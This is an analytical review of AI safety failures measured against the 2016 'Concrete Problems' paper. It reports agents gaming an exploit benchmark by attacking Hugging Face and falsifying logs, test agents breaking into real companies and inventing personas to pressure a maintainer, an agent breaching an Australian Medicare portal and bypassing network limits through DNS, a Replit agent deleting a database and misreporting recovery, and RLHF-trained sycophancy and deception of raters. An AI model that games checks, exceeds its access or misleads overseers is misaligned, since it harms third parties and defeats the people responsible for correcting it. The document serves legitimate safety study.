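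OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, reports what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at about 5 per cent in his summary of the findings, which has the same title as METR's report.

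Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve honestly. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that in many cases the specified weakness did not let an agent reach the flag, which the makers of ExploitGym had not intended. OpenAI says that its agents rarely gave up, and that those driving the incident used an exceptionally large amount of computation.

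Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the calculated flag would have earned full marks. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

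The agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. Some looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contain some falsified output, all of it in small tests. Others sought records of earlier ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, that might reveal how the scorer worked. METR concluded that this, rather than stealing answers, was the main reason for the attack. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, although it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer.

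METR's account of the motive is probably the better one, since its investigators traced the attack through about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

On either account, this was close to what Amodei and colleagues meant by reward hacking in 2016. The flag was a proxy for skill at exploiting a particular weakness, and the agents were trying to earn a pass without showing that skill. OpenAI also found that a training run contributing to the internal model had increasingly rewarded similar tricks, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of its tools. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it and received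 a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent briefly questioned whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

That copied package is a clearer example of reward hacking than the attack on Hugging Face, because it raised the agent's score while defeating the purpose of the task. OpenAI points out that the attack gained the agents nothing, so under a strict definition it was a failed attempt at reward hacking. It still resulted from the pursuit of a score, combined with broken tasks and weak security. Agents also took on one another's goals, and some stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. The 2016 paper's account of reward hacking does not explain this behavior, because it concerns a single agent and its reward.

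The incident is also hard to classify. It happened during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to tempt agents into cheating, and the victim was a real company outside the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe. METR did not check the report's claims. In August, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

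### How common is it?

All of these rates come from training or tests, so they don't measure how often customers' everyday requests end in reward hacking. Testers often choose tasks that are hard, impossible or easy to exploit, which raises the rate. Ulurmak and Kurban treat METR's cases as examples that depend on particular tasks and tools, and warn against using them to estimate how common the behaviour is.

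Rates were low on one broader test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), ranging from 0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 0.6 per cent, but a difference that small from the newer Claude models could be chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on text-based games with an exploitable flaw. When agents kept a memory of earlier games, two of five models showed no hacking. The other three often needed several games to discover the flaw, but once a model had exploited it, it almost always did so again. A short test could therefore miss hacking that would appear over longer use.

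Much also depends on the instructions. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered coding tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 did so in 76 per cent of tasks in one version.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used the same idea with newer models and 20 short programming tasks. In each task, four tests agreed with the specification and one contradicted it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its runs, Qwen in 69 per cent and DeepSeek in 65 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The researchers then told the models, in one added sentence, that the specification took priority over the tests, and none cheated in 280 further runs across seven models.

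This suggests that much of the cheating came from conflicting instructions. The agents were told to follow the specification, but also that their work would be accepted only if every test passed. But confusion cannot be the whole explanation, because the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95 per cent of runs and clearly told the user about it in only 27 per cent.

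Neither Claude model cheated in its 120 runs, which is encouraging but limited evidence. By the rule of three, the upper bound on each model's cheating rate is about 2.5 per cent, or 15 per cent if only the 20 different tasks count as independent trials. A model's refusal to endorse cheating when questioned is also weak evidence, since GPT-5.6 Sol had never endorsed a shortcut when Ozer and Nti asked it about hypothetical dilemmas.

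Falling rates of misbehaviour can also mislead. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Baker's experiment makes that concern reasonable, but it also makes the claim of improvement hard to test. To test it, researchers would need a detection method that developers had not used in training the model.

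The evidence does not support the larger claim that models trained this way develop a general drive for reward and will pursue it wherever they can. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) cites a study of reward-seeking models that found no sign of a general drive for self-preservation, or of attempts to gain reward beyond the task in hand. The evidence from the Hugging Face agents is inconclusive. They went to great lengths for a score, and some worked for the group at the expense of their own scores, but nearly all of this activity was still aimed at passing the same evaluation.

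The evidence is mixed on whether the problem grows with capability. The 2016 paper argued that more complex agents would find more ways to exploit their rewards, and OpenAI reports that its models' hacks have become more complex as the models have improved. No agent in 2016 could have broken into another company's servers to learn how a test worked. But more capable models do not always cheat more often. Among the models for which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* lists both results and exploit rates, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most successful and had an exploit rate of zero. How often a model cheats seems to depend heavily on its training and instructions, while greater capability increases the damage it can do by cheating.

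## Have side effects and unsafe exploration caused real harm?

An agent that hacks its reward benefits from a flaw in that reward, but a negative side effect can occur without any such benefit. The robot in the 2016 paper breaks the vase because the vase is in its way and its reward doesn't penalize breaking it. Amodei and colleagues discussed a penalty on impact as a remedy, which shows how hard it is to express "and don't break anything" as a number.

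### A penalty on impact

The penalty is easy to write down:

score = *R* − *λ* × *d*(*s*, *b*)

*R* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the agent leaves the world in, and *b* is a baseline state to compare it with. The function *d* measures the distance between the two states, and the weight *λ* sets how much that distance matters.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving the box straight across the room and 9 if it goes around the vase, because the detour takes longer. Without a penalty, it goes straight and breaks the vase. With a penalty, it takes the detour only if the weight times the distance that a broken vase adds is greater than the 1 point it loses by detouring. If a broken vase adds 0.2, the weight has to be above 5.

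The designer can't just pick an enormous weight, because moving the box changes the room too. If the moved box adds a distance of 1, and distances add up, the scores are:

| Weight *λ* | Straight through the vase | Detour | Do nothing | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 7 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 7 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | Takes the detour |
| 12 | −4.4 | −3 | 0 | Leaves the box where it is |

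Only weights between 5 and 9 produce what the designer wants here. If a broken vase added 0.1 instead of 0.2, no weight would work, because protecting the vase would require a weight above 10, and above 9 the robot stops moving the box at all.

The penalty therefore depends on how the designer measures distance. A robot that compares photographs of the room might rate moving a large box as a far bigger change than breaking a small vase. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which changes constantly if the robot's description of the room includes the position of the blades, but not at all if it includes only whether the fan is on. A good measure would give most weight to the changes people care about, but the designer could not list those changes in the first place.

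The baseline is just as hard to choose, since neither the room's starting state nor the result of doing nothing is a safe standard of comparison. The paper also suggests comparing the robot with a policy that engineers already know to be safe but inefficient, and improving on that policy. This could work for moving boxes, but only if someone already has a safe policy.

Another idea in the paper is to penalise the agent's power to change things, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. The best-known measure of this power, empowerment, counts in bits how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot penalised for empowerment might also smash the vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

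Amodei and colleagues also hoped that agents could learn a general penalty for side effects from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Language models have arguably learned something similar from human writing. A chatbot can usually explain why nobody should delete a customer's records. But an agent may not act on that knowledge, which began to matter in practice once companies gave language models tools.

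### The Replit database

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything in the live system. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

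The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. Vanlightly, who writes about software, recounts that Lemkin ignored this and restored the database. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation described a way to undo database changes. The software-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), nevertheless mentions "permanent data loss", which seems to be mistaken. The known harm was disruption and lost time.

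The rival explanation is that the agent had excessive permissions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. That separation would probably have prevented the loss, so the permissions explain how the agent could delete the data, but not why it did so during a freeze.

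The agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and the same agent had just been wrong about recovery. But if it did misread the empty results to mean there was nothing to lose, the fault was in its perception rather than its objective, and the deletion would not count as a side effect on the stricter test.

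Lemkin's case also differs from the vase example. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned in 2016 that designers could not mention everything an agent might damage. Lemkin had mentioned the live system and the agent damaged it anyway, so a longer list of things to protect would not have helped him.

Vanlightly came across another case a few days later, in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. Both failures happened in actual use, so they rank above any laboratory result on the scale of evidence, but neither is known to have done lasting damage to anyone else.

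### Anthropic's tests reach real companies

A year later, models harmed outsiders during tests of their hacking skill. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. On 30 July 2026 it announced that in six of them, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

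Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which AI models got into companies' real systems. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, the most serious impact Anthropic found. In another, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into one company's online application. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

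Anthropic attributes the incidents to misconfiguration. It had told the models to break into fictional companies and said that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The models had ordinary safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions.

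Some of the harm might not have happened if the models had known that the companies were real. The research model broke into its target but stopped when it found evidence that the target had no connection with the exercise. Its false belief that the target was part of the exercise explains nearly everything it did. Mythos 5 noted early on that releasing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

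Misconfiguration therefore explains how Opus 4.7 reached the company, and perhaps why it began the attack, but it explains much less well why the model continued. Those four runs are the closest of the six to a negative side effect, because the model kept harming an outsider to finish its task. Anthropic says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

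Anthropic also notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, which it says is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. It rightly warns against reading much into this, because the models faced different situations. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the more reassuring explanation. At the time of its announcement, it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

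### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

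In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the five other models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by one agent.

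AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off, to see the most the models could do. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised AISI's technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended limits.

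These conditions probably made the behaviour much more likely, but AISI does not think the faulty prompts explain all of it, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed for a legitimate solution. Switching off a filter explains why nothing blocked an action, but not why an agent would deceive a stranger. The agent's beliefs would matter more, and AISI's evidence is mixed on whether it knew the people were real.

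Pinsent Masons mentions another suspicion, that such incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. This seems unlikely in AISI's case, because AISI has no model to sell and GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its rules.

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner didn't want. The comparison fits the fake identities quite well, because AISI wanted the agent to solve a puzzle and that goal didn't mention the volunteer, whom the agent treated much like the vase.

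### The Medicare portal

Both sets of tests asked agents to break into something, so the agents arguably did roughly what they were told, but in the wrong place. In contrast, the internal OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been asked to research medical spending, not to break into anything.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public material. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI told the agency responsible for Medicare that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the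 server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The harm was limited to unauthorised access and the effort of dealing with it, which included a government taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies. It still happened outside any intended test environment, and the victim had no part in the work.

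The Medicare breach looks less alarming given that the portal had a security flaw that let outsiders in and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Both facts help explain why the attempt succeeded, and the safeguards might have stopped the agent from trying. But the agent was doing ordinary research, and it had met a refusal before it looked for another way in. The breach is probably the best evidence among these cases for the 2016 prediction about side effects, because the agent treated the website's security as something it could sacrifice to find figures on spending.

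The evidence is weaker because outsiders can't see what the agent had been told. If it was told to use only public sources, this is a case of disobedience, like Replit's. If it wasn't, the incident fits the definition of a negative side effect almost exactly.

The number of incidents known by early December is a poor guide to how many happened in the autumn, because breaches can take months to become public. OpenAI's security team had documented the Australian breach by 12 August, after reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, and the public learned of the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. With the same delay,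 a breach on 1 October 2026 would not become public until January 2027.

### Harm done while learning

Safe exploration concerns systems that are still learning, whereas Replit's agent was doing a job for a customer and the models at Anthropic and AISI were being tested. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. A little prior knowledge is enough to see that the book is safer.

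A language model explores by producing many answers to the same task, some of them unusual, and training then makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. This is harmless as long as the answers are only text, but an answer that a computer carries out as a command can do damage before anyone has scored it. A penalty in the reward trains the model to avoid the action next time but cannot prevent the first attempt.

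Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Missing Half* that such damage is possible. They trained eight small language models on ordinary programming problems and ran the code the models wrote. They also gave the models background information, such as that one of their developers would lose out if the company adopted a rival model. In one example, a model's solution to a routine problem included an extra command that deleted the rival model. The deletion earned no reward, so it was not reward hacking.

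With background information alone, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B took at least one harmful action in 74 per cent of training runs, compared with 3 to 29 per cent for the other seven models. A single harmful action was enough for a run to count, so the rate per answer may be far lower. The researchers also wrote the background stories to create temptations, so this is a constructed demonstration.

An unprompted case came from OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An agent in a training run had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. OpenAI meant it to have access only to a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that the incident happened during reinforcement learning, the kind of training the 2016 paper discussed.

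Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the sequence of events from OpenAI's report. When its searches failed, the agent guessed which published test the question came from, downloaded that test from the stored copy of the web and looked for the answer, which was an attempt at reward hacking. The agent then found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. After a harmless trial question worked, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked how to get wider internet access.

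OpenAI abandoned the training of one model after an internet access breach and paused other work on its most capable models. No outsider is known to have been harmed, and Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the incident as less severe than earlier ones.

Some features of this case fit the 2016 meaning of unsafe exploration well. The agent was in training and tried things to find out what its environment would allow. OpenAI also says that the reward "already correctly penalised this behaviour". If that is accurate, the agent acted this way despite a correct objective, as the paper describes.

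Other features fit less well. The agent found the gap while looking for an answer, not by trying actions at random. Each step was a response to the failure of the one before, much as in the Medicare breach. An agent that had finished its training might have done the same. The trial also did no serious or irreversible harm, so it was at most a near miss.

The rival explanation, which OpenAI partly accepts, is that the network restrictions had a gap. OpenAI had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The gap explains why the agent's attempt worked but not why the agent made it, and OpenAI says it treats the circumvention of restrictions as misalignment, not just as a network fault.

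The incident also bears on bounded exploration, a remedy that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed in 2016. Engineers let an agent act freely inside an area where they can recover from even its worst action. OpenAI meant its closed training environment to be such an area, but the boundary had a gap. The paper also considered having a person check risky actions, and warned that an agent might act too fast or too often for that. In September the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

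The Medicare breach may have been a more harmful example of unsafe exploration, but accounts differ on whether the agent was being trained or evaluated. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* says the breach happened during a training exercise, but also quotes OpenAI as saying it happened during an evaluation. If the agent was in training, a system that was still learning intruded on a real organisation. An evaluation normally leaves the model unchanged, so a breach during one would count only as a side effect.

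There is less evidence of physical harm from exploration, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated with crashing helicopters and faulty industrial controls. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but there is no evidence that the car was trying out new ways of driving at the time. The paper also noted that engineers often train robots in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Software agents are harder to train this way because a realistic search task requires something like the real internet.

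OpenAI could help settle how well the September case fits by publishing how often agents in that run tried to get round the restrictions, and whether they tried less often as the penalties accumulated. A steady fall in attempts would suggest that the agent was still learning where the limits were, as the 2016 paper described. If the attempts stayed as frequent or increased, the agent would more likely have learned the habit from other rewards.

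## Have weak oversight and unfamiliar data caused failures in use?

The agents in the previous section did damage because they could act on other people's computers. Distributional shift can cause failures even in software that only gives advice. Some of the best records of these failures come from hospitals, where doctors usually find out later whether a patient was ill, so researchers can count how often a model was wrong.

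### Three ways for data to change

A prediction model in a hospital takes inputs *x*, such as age and blood tests, and estimates an outcome *y*, such as whether the patient will develop a disease. The patients it meets may differ from the patients it learned from in:

- The inputs, *p*(*x*). A hospital begins to treat more elderly patients. The disease looks the same at each age as before, but the model learned from few people of that age.
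- How common the outcome is, *p*(*y*). The hospital moves the model from intensive care to a general ward, where far fewer patients have the disease.
- The relation between the two, *p*(*y*|*x*). Doctors used to order a certain blood test only for patients who worried them, and now they order it for everyone. The order was once a warning sign and no longer means anything.

These changes often come together, and a change in how common a disease is also alters what an alarm means. Take a test that raises an alarm for 80 per cent of ill patients (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90 per cent of healthy ones (its specificity). Here is what happens when 1,000 patients take it:

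| | 20% of patients are ill | 2% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 14% |

The test works equally well in both columns. Its alarms are less reliable in the second because there are more healthy patients who could trigger false alarms and fewer ill patients to detect.

A hospital that knows the new rate can correct for this. An alarm multiplies the odds of illness by 0.8/0.1 = 8, so odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1 (67 per cent), and odds of 2 to 98 become 16 to 98 (14 per cent). The correction gives doctors an accurate probability, but 86 per cent of the alarms will still be false. If the relation between inputs and illness has changed, the hospital can't correct the probability with a formula like this and needs new cases with known outcomes.

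### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, plays a part in a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

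In 2021 researchers at Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7 per cent), and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 per cent). It sent alerts for 18 per cent of all stays, but only 12 per cent of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the model had an AUC of 0.63 in Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

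The model did better on Epic's data than elsewhere, and part of that gap had causes other than distributional shift. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. A billing code is a proxy for illness, so this part of the failure is closer to a wrong objective than to distributional shift. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so some of the model's predictions probably reflected suspicions that doctors already had.

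COVID-19 then changed who was in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID case. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The inputs had certainly shifted, but the model may not have failed, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. The researchers did not measure how many of the extra alerts were right.

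Better evidence of shift came five years later, from a test of Epic's second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and kept the old model running silently. The definition of sepsis and the old model's formula were the same everywhere, but the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Differences between the hospitals' patients and records must account for most of that range.

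Epic had changed several things in the second version, which it released in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a model that each hospital trains on its own patients, with a large set of decision trees in place of the fixed formula and a clinical definition of sepsis as the outcome. It beat the old model at all four health systems, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. But the results still differed a good deal from place to place when the researchers set each system's threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

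| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which by itself would have made Michigan's alarms more reliable. They were less reliable, so the patients or their records must have differed in other ways too. Wong and colleagues think sepsis is harder to predict in complicated patients who develop it after they arrive, and Michigan had many of these. The thresholds differ so much that a hospital could not safely use another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases.

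All four systems had trained the new model on their own patients first, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from local training and how much from the better definition. Epic reported that, by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model and more than 100 health organisations were still using the old one.

### Other hospital models

A model's performance can also decline while it remains in the same setting. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each veteran's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. They applied it to more than five million veterans a year. Among those it ranked in the riskiest tenth, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3 per cent for the 2016 scores to 14.3 per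 cent for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,300 more false positives.

The study's figures suggest that the loss arose mainly because admissions and deaths became rarer. The share of veterans with these outcomes fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent, which alone accounts for nearly all the loss, much as in the worked example. The score sorted veterans about as well as before, since in each year it picked out about 48 per cent of those who went on to be admitted or die. Kolla and colleagues also point to shifts in 19 inputs, including telehealth use and several laboratory results, but the drift was no smaller when they retrained the model without those inputs.

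*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation, which left the models unchanged. None maintained its performance from pre-release tests. Their predicted probabilities often became unreliable before their ranking of patients did. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients, which suggests that a new way of recording laboratory results can reduce a model's performance as much as a new kind of patient can. Four anonymous systems are too few to show how common such declines are.

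Some models perform well at new sites. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested a different sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, at four sites in a community health system and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls deterioration over time a risk rather than a certainty. It cites a study that found deterioration in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that will get worse.

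It is much harder to say how many patients these failures hurt. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure the new model's effect on deaths, and Kopanitsa did not study patient outcomes. A missed case harms someone only if staff also overlook the illness and would have acted on an alert. The first Epic model may have helped a little, since it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The clearest problem is wasted attention. In the Michigan test, staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

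This fits the 2016 view that a system which only makes recommendations can do only limited harm. It also supports the concern in that paper about silent failures, since Epic's model kept producing normal-looking scores and the Michigan results appeared three years after the model's release. Hospitals still have not solved this problem. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring models in use but have not agreed on which measurements should trigger action.

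### Why approval can reward a wrong answer

A hospital can eventually check a sepsis score against what happened to the patient. For much of what language models write, establishing the right answer takes a lot of work, so developers ask people to judge the output instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the language model using a reward model built from these judgments. The over-optimisation experiments described earlier concerned errors in the reward model. Scalable oversight is also difficult because the people judging the output may be wrong.

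Suppose raters approve every correct answer and also a share *f* of the wrong ones. If a model is right with probability *c*, the share of its answers that they approve is

approval = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*

With *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.4, raters approve 70 per cent of answers. If the model gets better at the task and *c* rises to 0.6, approval rises to 76 per cent. If it instead gets better only at arguing for its wrong answers and *f* rises to 0.6, approval rises to 80 per cent. Training on approval therefore favours the second change, unless persuasion is much harder to learn than the task.

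### OpenAI's flattering update

The best-known failure of this kind in a product came from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025. Users found that the updated model flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

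In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". In a longer account, it explained that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

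OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The automated tests had good results, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. That trial, like the new reward, relied on users' reactions, so it was poorly suited to catching errors in the reward. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

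OpenAI knew that it did not want its models to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. In this respect the case matches the problem of scalable oversight that Amodei and colleagues described. But the match is imperfect, because a test for flattery was practical, and a week after the release OpenAI was already adding one. Better management would probably have prevented this failure without any advance in oversight.

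The explanation also depends on trusting OpenAI. The company called it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment testing whether the flattery stopped without the thumbs-up reward. Fortune reported a hacker's claim that changes to the model's hidden instructions could have caused the problem. OpenAI says new instructions reduced much of the harm that Sunday, so instructions affected the behaviour, but this doesn't show that they started it.

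About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update reached many people during the few days it was in use. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health but did not describe any specific person the update had harmed.

### Can training teach a model to mislead its raters?

Training on approval could also produce errors that people cannot see, which would be more serious than flattery, which is fairly easy to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two kinds of task. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide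 whether it worked. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid participants more for correct judgements.

Each rater judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The question-answering model went through training twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with one built from general user preferences. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct:

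| Task and reward | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the models had barely improved at the tasks. Raters who checked programs spent slightly longer on those written after training, so they had not become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

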